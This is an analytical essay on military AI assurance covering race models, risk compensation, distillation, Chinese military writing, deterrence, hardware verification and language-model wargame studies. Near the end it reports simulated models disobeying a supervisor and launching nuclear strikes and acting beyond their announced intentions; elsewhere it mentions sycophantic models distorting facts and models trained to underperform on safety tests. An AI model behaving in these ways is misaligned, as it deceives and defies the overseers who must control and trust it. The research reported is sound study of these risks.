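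In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. They note that the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ* with equal probability. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

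*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The minus sign in the score reflects the assumption that safety slows a team down. A team that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its score by 0.1. If *μ* is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain this way, so teams have less incentive to reduce safety.

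A close rival raises the risk. Suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the runner-up from overtaking. This level is the lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of a disaster is 25 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of a disaster rises to 75 per cent.

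More information can also raise the risk. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

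Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, based on an average rival. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When every capability is public, even a strong leader takes more risks if it has a close rival. In the model, knowing nothing is always safest, but the order of the other two cases can change, as it does in the third row, where enmity falls to 0.5. By this logic, published test scores and good intelligence about a rival's AI could make both sides less careful. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

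The model probably exaggerates how reckless armed forces would be with ordinary weapons. In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whereas an enemy usually benefits when a weapon fails. If the runner-up gets 0.2 instead of 0 when the leader's system fails, the leader's safety in the close race with a lead of 0.2 rises from 0.25 to 0.4, because the runner-up can gain by waiting for that failure.

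The chance of a disaster also depends on how much speed a team loses for each unit of safety. If this loss is *k*, the score is *c* − *ks*, and Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *k* at 1. Only the ranking of the scores affects who wins, so halving *k* is equivalent to doubling *μ*. With two teams, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, that reduces the chance of a disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. If *k* is zero or negative, no team gains by reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety.

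If alignment involves no trade-off, as Rosenblatt and Berg claim, then *k* is zero or negative. That may be true of the X-62A's automatic limits, but it is false of a six-month inspection. There is no reason to expect *k* to be the same for all kinds of assurance.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a country doesn't have to lower its safety standards to win, and that doing so could put the United States at a disadvantage against China because adversaries would exploit the faults in hastily adopted AI. They also point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. This suggests that rivalry doesn't have to drive safety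 standards down, though nuclear power stations affect a military contest much less directly than weapons do. Khlaaf and Myers West do not estimate how much faulty AI would disadvantage a country in a war.

### When safer methods make room for more risk

Better safety methods can also let competitors seek higher performance from their systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this effect, based on a working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. The model centers on a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. Greater performance brings a larger reward if the company avoids a disaster.

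A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would become safer. It could instead use the improvement to raise performance and beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, calls this risk compensation. When people use seat belts or bicycle helmets, the extra risks they take usually cancel only part of the safety benefit, but competition between companies can cancel all of it.

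A simple formula, invented for illustration, reproduces the effect. Two rivals choose performance levels *p* and *q*. The first rival's system fails with probability *p*/*A*, where *A* measures the quality of its safety methods, and the rival tries to maximise

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *p*/*A*).

Each side's payoff is its share of the contest multiplied by the chance that its system works. If both rivals have methods of the same quality, *A*, each does best by choosing performance *p* = *A*/3, and each system then fails a third of the time. Doubling *A* doubles both sides' performance but leaves the failure rate unchanged.

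The result changes if technology limits performance. Suppose no system's performance can exceed 50. When *A* is 120, each rival chooses 40, and when *A* is 150, each chooses 50. The failure rate is a third in both cases. If *A* then rises to 300, performance stays at 50 and the failure rate falls to a sixth. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model, where small safety improvements may not reduce risk until companies reach the performance limit, after which every further improvement does. The group adds that a safety improvement might also raise the limit, a possibility the model leaves out.

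So assurance should prevent the most failures in a force that already pushes its AI as hard as it can. In a cautious force, it would mostly improve performance. CNAS's argument for assurance relies on a cautious force lifting its restrictions on AI, a deliberate form of risk compensation that would also produce most of the military advantage.

An advantage requires one side to be ahead. In the invented example, without the limit on performance, suppose that *A* is 200 for one side and 100 for the other. The first side chooses a performance of about 57 and the second about 38. The first side's share of the contest rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and its failure rate falls from 33 to 28 per cent. The second side's failure rate rises to 38 per cent as it tries to keep up. If the second side then copies the better methods, the shares return to 50 per cent and both failure rates to 33 per cent,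 so the first side's advantage lasts only as long as the copying takes.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which competitors split their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing power can change. In this model, subsidising the more careful competitor reliably makes the race safer only if that competitor is much more careful than its rivals. A country that subsidises its own laboratories on safety grounds would therefore need good evidence that they are far more careful than foreign ones.

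According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competitors' knowledge of capabilities is an important influence on risk in both the model of Armstrong and colleagues and a working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

### More missions, more successes and more failures

Risk compensation can occur without an arms race. Suppose a force flies 100 drone missions with a failure rate of 2 per cent. If assurance halves the rate and commanders respond by flying 300 missions, the expected number of failures rises from two to three.

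| | Missions | Failure rate | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assurance | 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 |
| After assurance, same use | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| After assurance, three times the use | 300 | 1% | 3 | 297 |

The force has about three times as many successes as before and one more failure, so both its advantage and the total harm have grown. If assurance halves the failure rate but use more than doubles, total failures rise.

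The commanders' decision may still be reasonable. The 200 extra missions bring 198 successes and two failures, so they are worth flying unless one failure does more harm than 99 successes do good. But if a failure means a bomb on the wrong house, the people inside suffer the harm and get none of the benefit from the successes. Modeling Cooperation lists harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation among the conditions that make risk compensation more likely with new technology.

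Commanders might also use the assured drones for harder missions. Suppose the 200 extra missions are over a city, where the drones fail 4 per cent of the time. Total failures rise to nine, and the overall failure rate is 3 per cent, higher than before assurance. An auditor who compared only the two overall rates would conclude that assurance had made the drones worse, even though it had halved the failure rate on the original missions.

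Hawley describes a similar case, the US Army's heavy reliance on the Patriot's automatic mode after 1991. That reliance followed a disputed combat record rather than proofs or inspection, so it is only indirect evidence of how commanders would respond to real assurance.

### What a rival can copy

The side that pays for research into assurance may not keep the benefit. Anyone can already use seL4, many techniques for verifying networks and some of TrojAI's backdoor detectors.

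Chinese military research already uses methods from the open literature. *Optimizing Air Defense and Missile Defense Strategies with Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2025) describes a learned controller for air and missile defence, in which one layer ranks incoming targets and another assigns interceptors. To make the controller's decisions explainable, the team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology added Grad-CAM and LIME, two well-known explanation methods that anyone can download, and fed the explanations back into training. The team didn't have to invent either method, but it also took on whatever weaknesses they have.

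Rivals can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to reproduce the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only the teacher's outputs, so the method works even when the owner keeps the model secret. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason why Chinese models have caught up. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between the top US and Chinese models on one leaderboard at 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023. The scores don't show how much of that change came from copying and how much from Chinese companies' own research, and a public leaderboard is a poor measure of military usefulness.

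Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. This copies the teacher's skills, but the student has different weights, so a proof about the teacher, or a map of which internal parts cause which outputs, doesn't apply to the student. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. A rival that distils an American model would still have to test and inspect the copy, or use it without those checks.

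Elbaum similarly argues that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient for an advantage, because armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy them. He wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff in AI companies and, when those staff spot a breakthrough, to arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release. He also wants it to adapt the models quickly, using fresh data from the field and automated safety checks. If the exclusive period were three months, a force that needed one month to field a model would have a two-month lead, while a force that needed six months for assurance would have none.

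Test data, trained staff and procedures probably spread more slowly than methods do. A rival can download a verifier in minutes. It can't download 10,000 labelled pictures of its opponent's secret trials, or an engineer who has learned from experience which assumptions tend to fail. If a method is public from the start, a force's lead is

(rival's time to put it into use) − (its own time to put it into use).

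If one force takes 18 months to adopt a method and its rival takes 30, the first force leads by a year, even if the rival invented it. Any rival that wanted to use seL4 could have started during the eight years between DARPA's helicopter trials and the Air Force's plan for the Reaper.

### What Chinese military writers say about trust

If a lack of trust also limits what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does with AI, better assurance would give an opportunity to whichever side used it first. But if the PLA is willing to field systems it does not trust, the United States might invest in assurance while the PLA fields AI faster.

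*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and 16 came from defence companies and their research institutes. One article calls explainability a main bottleneck in AI development. Other writers fear that people won't trust recommendations they can't explain, and that soldiers will use untrustworthy systems badly or not at all. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave a similar warning in 2021. Most of the Chinese writers thought the United States was ahead, while many American officials worry that China is.

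Some of their other complaints concern data and testing, where advances spread slowly. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some military data exists only on paper. Even data from a real battle may be hard to label correctly, because the enemy will have tried to hide what happened. The writers also want common standards for testing, and they note that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A published proof tool would not supply the missing data, standards or testing skill. If these complaints are accurate, a lead in test data and testing skill could last longer than a lead in methods, which makes the Pentagon's cuts to its own test office look riskier.

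More recent Chinese writing raises similar problems with a different emphasis. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. They report that PLA decision-makers increasingly recognise that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The articles mention scarce data, inadequate algorithms, backdoors, and commanders who know too little about AI. Wang and colleagues found little about AI escaping human control or escalating a conflict, although several of the writers Bresnick read worried about both. The PLA's priorities may have changed, or the two reviews may have covered different journals.

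The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, insists that commanders must keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. Among articles mentioning AI, the share that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over it rose from 4.7 per cent in 2018 (45 of 967) to 6.1 per cent in 2025 (153 of 2,513).

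The newspaper argues for human control partly because only a person can answer for a decision in war. The Week (2025), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, adds that human control is also meant to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature". Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that distort facts to please their users. A sycophantic planning model could produce a convincing explanation for whatever its commander already wanted to do, so asking it for more explanations would make the problem worse.

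According to Lim, Xi Jinping's purges create a further obstacle that better methods can't remove. The purges have left only two of the seven seats on China's top military commission filled, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. If they do, a planning model that relies on their reports will give bad advice even with flawless software. Systems that get their data mainly from sensors are less exposed to this problem. Lim found many articles about poor training data and some about fabricated data, but none that linked the purges to the data AI depends on. Censorship could explain the lack of such articles, so their absence doesn't prove that officers have missed the danger.

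Chinese researchers are trying to make learned controllers for air combat easier for pilots to understand and trust. *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that picks out the key decision points in a drone's flight path and estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. The South China Morning Post has reported a bolder Chinese claim to have solved the black-box problem in air combat. Neither source is evidence that pilots in service use such a system or fight better with it.

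PLA buyers appear to want speed. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). Most of those they examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting rapidly. The PLA also hopes that decision aids will make up for weaknesses in its officers. That could lead it to rely on AI for the same decisions that its newspaper says require human judgement. The requests don't show which systems worked or entered service.

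Judging by these writings, the PLA and the Pentagon share the same bottleneck and have the same conflicting wishes. Bresnick cautions that the authors may not know about secret projects and that some may censor themselves, and he doesn't claim that they influence the PLA. No decisive evidence has come to light, such as a Chinese commander refusing to field a capable system because nobody could explain it.

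### The missing numbers

The results of the race models depend on the values people put into them, and nobody has measured the most important ones. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities have a 67 per cent chance of disaster if *μ* is 1 and a 10 per cent chance if *μ* is 10. No published evidence establishes which value is closer to the truth for military AI, or whether one value could describe drones, planning software and missile defence together.

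Researchers could measure some of the missing numbers. To estimate how much assurance slows development, a defence ministry could give two equally skilled teams the same task and budget, require only one to meet an assurance standard, and record how long each takes to reach the same performance. Analysts could detect risk compensation if mission logs included the difficulty of each mission as well as the result, because they could then tell safer drones on harder missions from drones that had become less safe. It is harder to measure how long a rival takes to copy a published method, because the date on which a foreign army first relies on it is usually secret.

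Enmity may be impossible to measure because it depends on how bad each government thinks the other's success would be. That view can change within days in a crisis, and both governments have reasons to misstate it.

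## Deterrence theory and simulated crises

Verifiable or interpretable AI might also help a country before any fighting starts, by deterring an attack or keeping a crisis from becoming a war that neither side wants. These benefits depend partly on what a rival government believes about systems it usually can't inspect.

### A threat and a promise

Deterrence means convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The defender can show that an attack would probably fail, or that its consequences would be unacceptable whether or not it succeeded.

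The threat has to come with a promise. A rival must believe that it will suffer if it attacks, and also that it will be safe if it doesn't. Suppose that a rival gains *G* from an attack that goes unpunished, loses *L* if the defender punishes it, and loses *H* if it holds back and the other side attacks anyway. Let *c* be the chance it gives to punishment, and *b* the chance it gives to an attack in spite of its restraint. It does better by holding back when

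(1 − *c*)*G* − *cL* < −*bH*, or *c* > (*G* + *bH*)/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 10 and *L* and *H* both at 40, a rival that fully trusts the promise will hold back if it thinks punishment is more than 20 per cent likely. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of being attacked even if it holds back, it must think punishment is more than 60 per cent likely. If it is certain of being attacked either way, no threat can deter it.

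Assurance could make the threat of retaliation more credible. If a government would retaliate 90 per cent of the time but its weapons work only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of punishment is 54 per cent. Weapons that work 95 per cent of the time raise it to about 86 per cent. If the rival sees an even chance of being attacked whatever it does, only the more reliable weapons deter it.

Assurance could also support the promise by preventing accidents. Suppose armed patrol drones meet a rival's aircraft 200 times during a crisis, and each meeting carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental shot. The chance of at least one accidental shot is 18 per cent. If a proved safety limit cuts the risk per meeting to 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

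However, a system that people can always stop may make a weaker threat, because the rival knows that the leader can back down at the last moment. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne (2026) summarises in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a rival also has less reason to believe a government's promise of restraint if nobody can stop the weapon, so giving up control to strengthen a threat could weaken deterrence.

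### Inspecting a missile and inspecting a model

Any government can claim its systems are verified, so the claim alone should persuade few people in a rival government. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that outsiders can't tell from a model's code or learned weights whether it would make a conflict worse.

Nuclear inspectors have had something easier to measure than AI. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two missiles looked identical from outside; Help Net Security says only that their first stages were identical. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard.

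A similar treaty might allow drones that defend a country's own airspace and ban drones that choose targets across the border. The two kinds of drone might be identical except for their software. An inspector with full access to a drone's neural network would still have to work out what it would do in a future crisis. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability can't yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. The TrojAI detectors gave useful warnings about planted faults, but a government that wanted to deceive foreign inspectors could first practise evading such detectors. It could also load a different model an hour after the inspectors left, which is much quicker than swapping a missile's warheads.

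A formal proof is easier to share. A rival could check the proof of a drone's geofence with its own proof assistant, without trusting the people who wrote the proof. The check would show whether the software has the stated property, but the rival would still need to know that the drones in service run that software and that their sensors report their true position.

Opening a system to inspection can also make it less secure, a trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman examine in their work on arms control. Suppose a rival believes that a missile-defence network works 60 per cent of the time, when it actually works 95 per cent. The owner lets the rival's experts examine the model and its test results. The experts are convinced of the higher figure, but they also find a way to confuse the model that cuts its success rate to 50 per cent, which is lower than the rival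 first assumed.

Inspection can expose a system's weaknesses, so even the owner of an excellent system has good reason to refuse it, and a rival can't conclude much from a refusal. The risk is greatest for systems like target detectors, whose weights help an attacker find weaknesses, and smallest for properties that hold even when the enemy knows the whole design. DARPA's verified quadcopter withstood attackers who had its source code, so its owner would lose little by showing that code to a rival.

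### Verified claims through hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose avoiding the trade-off by building part of the inspector's job into AI chips. In outline, the scheme would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor inside a tamper-proof case.
2. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip.
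3. It signs statements with a secret key. For example, it might certify that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure or the model.
4. If anyone tampers with the case, the device wipes the key and can no longer sign anything.

The design would be open source so that every government could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. The case would have to resist a hostile state's engineers, who could work on captured or purchased chips for as long as they liked.

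A signed statement could also give a model's score on an agreed safety test while keeping the model private. That would reveal less than an open inspection, but the score is only as reliable as the test. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that work even on models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. A government could train its model this way to hide what the model can do.

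They describe claims about weapons as even more speculative. A chip in a drone might certify which limits are programmed into the drone's behaviour, but the owner could replace the chip when a conflict began. Such a claim could reassure a rival during routine patrols, but it would do much less to reassure one that feared a surprise attack, because a government planning such an attack would replace the chip beforehand.

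Other proposals rely on physical signs of what a data centre is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing to an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where someone hid model training inside declared everyday use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, but describes the highest level of audit it discusses as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

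These methods are closer than interpretability to counting neutrons, because they measure something physical. But they measure only the amount and kind of computing a country does. A rival that learned a data centre had trained a large model would not know whether the model was reliable or which weapons it would control. Smaller projects may also escape notice. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research needs relatively few chips and is harder to detect than the subjects of past treaties.

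### When reliability frightens a rival

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. A country that could reliably find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would remove that ability. The rival might then decide to use its weapons before it lost them.

This would be difficult even with very reliable systems. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker's errors are independent, the chances of destroying every launcher are as follows.

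| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The last small gains in reliability matter most, and they are the hardest to establish. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, an attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a president might hear that an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons, but that nobody could test the attack in advance. Her colleague Sam Winter-Levy added that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would probably make victory meaningless.

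The rival can't see the potential attacker's doubts and may plan for the worst. In the deterrence formula, its fear of an attack raises *b*, so the same threat is less likely to deter it. Assurance can therefore make war more likely even if the side that has it would never dare to strike first.

Defenders have cheap countermeasures. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, they can put netting over roads, build decoy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater. But these measures take time, and Winter-Levy expects danger if AI improves faster than a rival can adapt. He also notes that a rival might not notice a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence. It would then have no reason to panic, but also no warning to start building decoys.

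Sensors could improve faster than military planning allows for. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and list the timing of such acceleration among the main uncertainties.

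The amount of fear that assurance causes depends on what the AI does. A highly reliable detector of mobile launchers threatens a rival's nuclear forces, but flight software proved correct for a transport aircraft does not.

### Sabotage of a leader's project

A rival might also attack the AI project instead of the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this theory, no state dares to make an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI because it knows that rivals will sabotage it. Their methods range from covert cyberattacks on a model's training to physical strikes on data centres.

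They give rivals two reasons for sabotage. The leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI against its rivals. Better assurance makes the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. If *k* is the chance that the leader keeps control, *U* the harm to the rival from an uncontrolled AI and *D* the harm from a controlled one, the rival expects harm of

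(1 − *k*)*U* + *kD*.

If *D* is smaller than *U*, a more controllable AI gives the rival less reason to act. If the two are equal because the rival thinks either outcome would destroy it, making the AI more controllable doesn't change the rival's reason to act. A lead in reliable AI then can't protect the leader from sabotage, and the leader would need to convince its rivals that it won't use the AI to dominate them.

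Winter-Levy doubts that dominance would follow so easily. He reminded Rodriguez that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its enormous technological advantage. He and Lalwani think a secure second strike would limit what even a far more advanced country could demand. If they are right, *D* is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues assume, and a rival has less reason to risk sabotage. The theory also depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. They can easily find a huge data centre but may struggle to find a small team that makes existing models more reliable.

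### Language models in simulated crises

Real nuclear crises are too rare to compare statistically, so researchers use wargames. Players take the roles of governments or commanders, receive a scenario and choose from the actions the rules allow. A referee or a program works out the results, and the game continues. Repeating the game with one feature changed can show how that feature affects the results. But the results also depend on invented rules, and players know that no lives are at stake.

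In newer studies, language models are the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with copies of one model controlling all of them. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action for escalation: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for military posturing, 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. They chose these weights themselves, so one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing by design.

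Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that game to test whether simple changes could make a model less likely to escalate. Payne had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked standalone multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, which produced far more data but didn't include an opponent who reacts.

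| Study | Models | Size | Measure of escalation | A change that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | Weighted score of actions | Nuclear share of actions: 0% for GPT-4, 7% for a version without safety training |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 small model | 10 simulations per treatment | The same score | A short prompt about de-escalation cut the score by 57% |
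| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Position on a ladder of 30 actions | With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 6 of 8 games instead of 0 of 4 |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Share choosing nuclear threats or use | 10% when advising the United States, 31% when advising North Korea |

All five models in the 2024 study escalated at first, and none showed significant de-escalation over the two weeks. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old. In Payne's games, which used models from 2025, each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games, and deliberate all-out nuclear war happened once. Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

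Part of that gap arises because small chances add up over many turns. An action with a 2 per cent chance on each turn has a 28 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 turns, which is about the average length of Payne's games. His rules may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, which could make any concession look like a step towards defeat, and the models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

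These results suggest that a rival would struggle to predict a country's AI. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often.

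Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Elbaum and Panter cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 by lowering the temperature almost to zero. The prompt that asked their model to think about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words and cut the score to 2.76. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging for operators who control the prompt, but it also suggests that an intruder or a careless officer could change a model's advice with a few words. They tested only one small model, and they didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so a model that always surrendered would score well.

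Good behaviour in one setting also did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that it lost all four, but it escalated sharply when it faced defeat by a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested either model only in calm conditions would have misjudged how it behaves in a crisis.

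Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations and that stronger reasoning often increased the risks. If deployed systems disobeyed orders in the same way, a government couldn't promise that they would hold back just because it had ordered them to.

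Payne's results also bear on threats. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for keeping its word, but it usually promised restraint, and its opponents took advantage. This fits the formula, in which a believed promise deters nobody without a believed threat.

The three games in which a model played itself only weakly support Payne's bolder claim that high credibility on both sides speeds up conflict. Two copies of Claude, which had high credibility with each other, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 had equally high credibility, but their game lasted all 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level earliest, on turn 1.

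None of these studies shows how human leaders would behave with AI advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would influence those decisions mainly through the options and assessments it gives leaders. Payne cites one comparison with people, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

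### What the rival has to see

Researchers could use Payne's game to test how much it matters whether a rival knows about assurance. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and the opponent saw the action without knowing that it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 ended up in an all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. Researchers could lower one side's accident rate in half of the games, then tell the opponent that side's rate in half of the games with the lower rate and half of those without it.

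Fewer accidents should help even if the opponent does not know about the change, because there will be fewer accidental shots to explain. Weapons that work better once a war has started should also help without the opponent's knowledge, and keeping that improvement secret may even be useful.

Telling a rival that assurance has made accidental strikes less likely could make the remaining accidents more dangerous, because the rival would be more inclined to think they were deliberate. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate strike and a 1 per cent chance of an accidental one. A rival that sees a strike should think it equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If assurance cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent and the rival knows this, it should be 91 per cent sure that a strike was deliberate. If its probability of retaliating equals that belief,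 the chance of a war by accident falls from 0.5 to 0.09 per cent. This is a little over a fivefold reduction, although accidents became ten times rarer.

For a threat to be more credible, the rival needs to believe only that the weapon works. Successful public trials or use in an earlier war could convince it without a proof or any access to the model. A promise of restraint is harder to demonstrate because the rival has to believe that the system won't do something, and a period without attacks could also precede a surprise attack. Evidence of a fixed limit, such as a proof of a drone's geofence that the rival can check, would help most with this, but it would also show the rival which areas the drone can't reach.

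Fear of a first strike depends on what the rival believes, whether or not the belief is true. A government that advertises how reliably its AI finds mobile launchers may strengthen its threat but destroy the promise not to strike first that should accompany it. If it keeps the capability secret, it avoids provoking that fear until a leak or a spy reveals it, possibly during a crisis.
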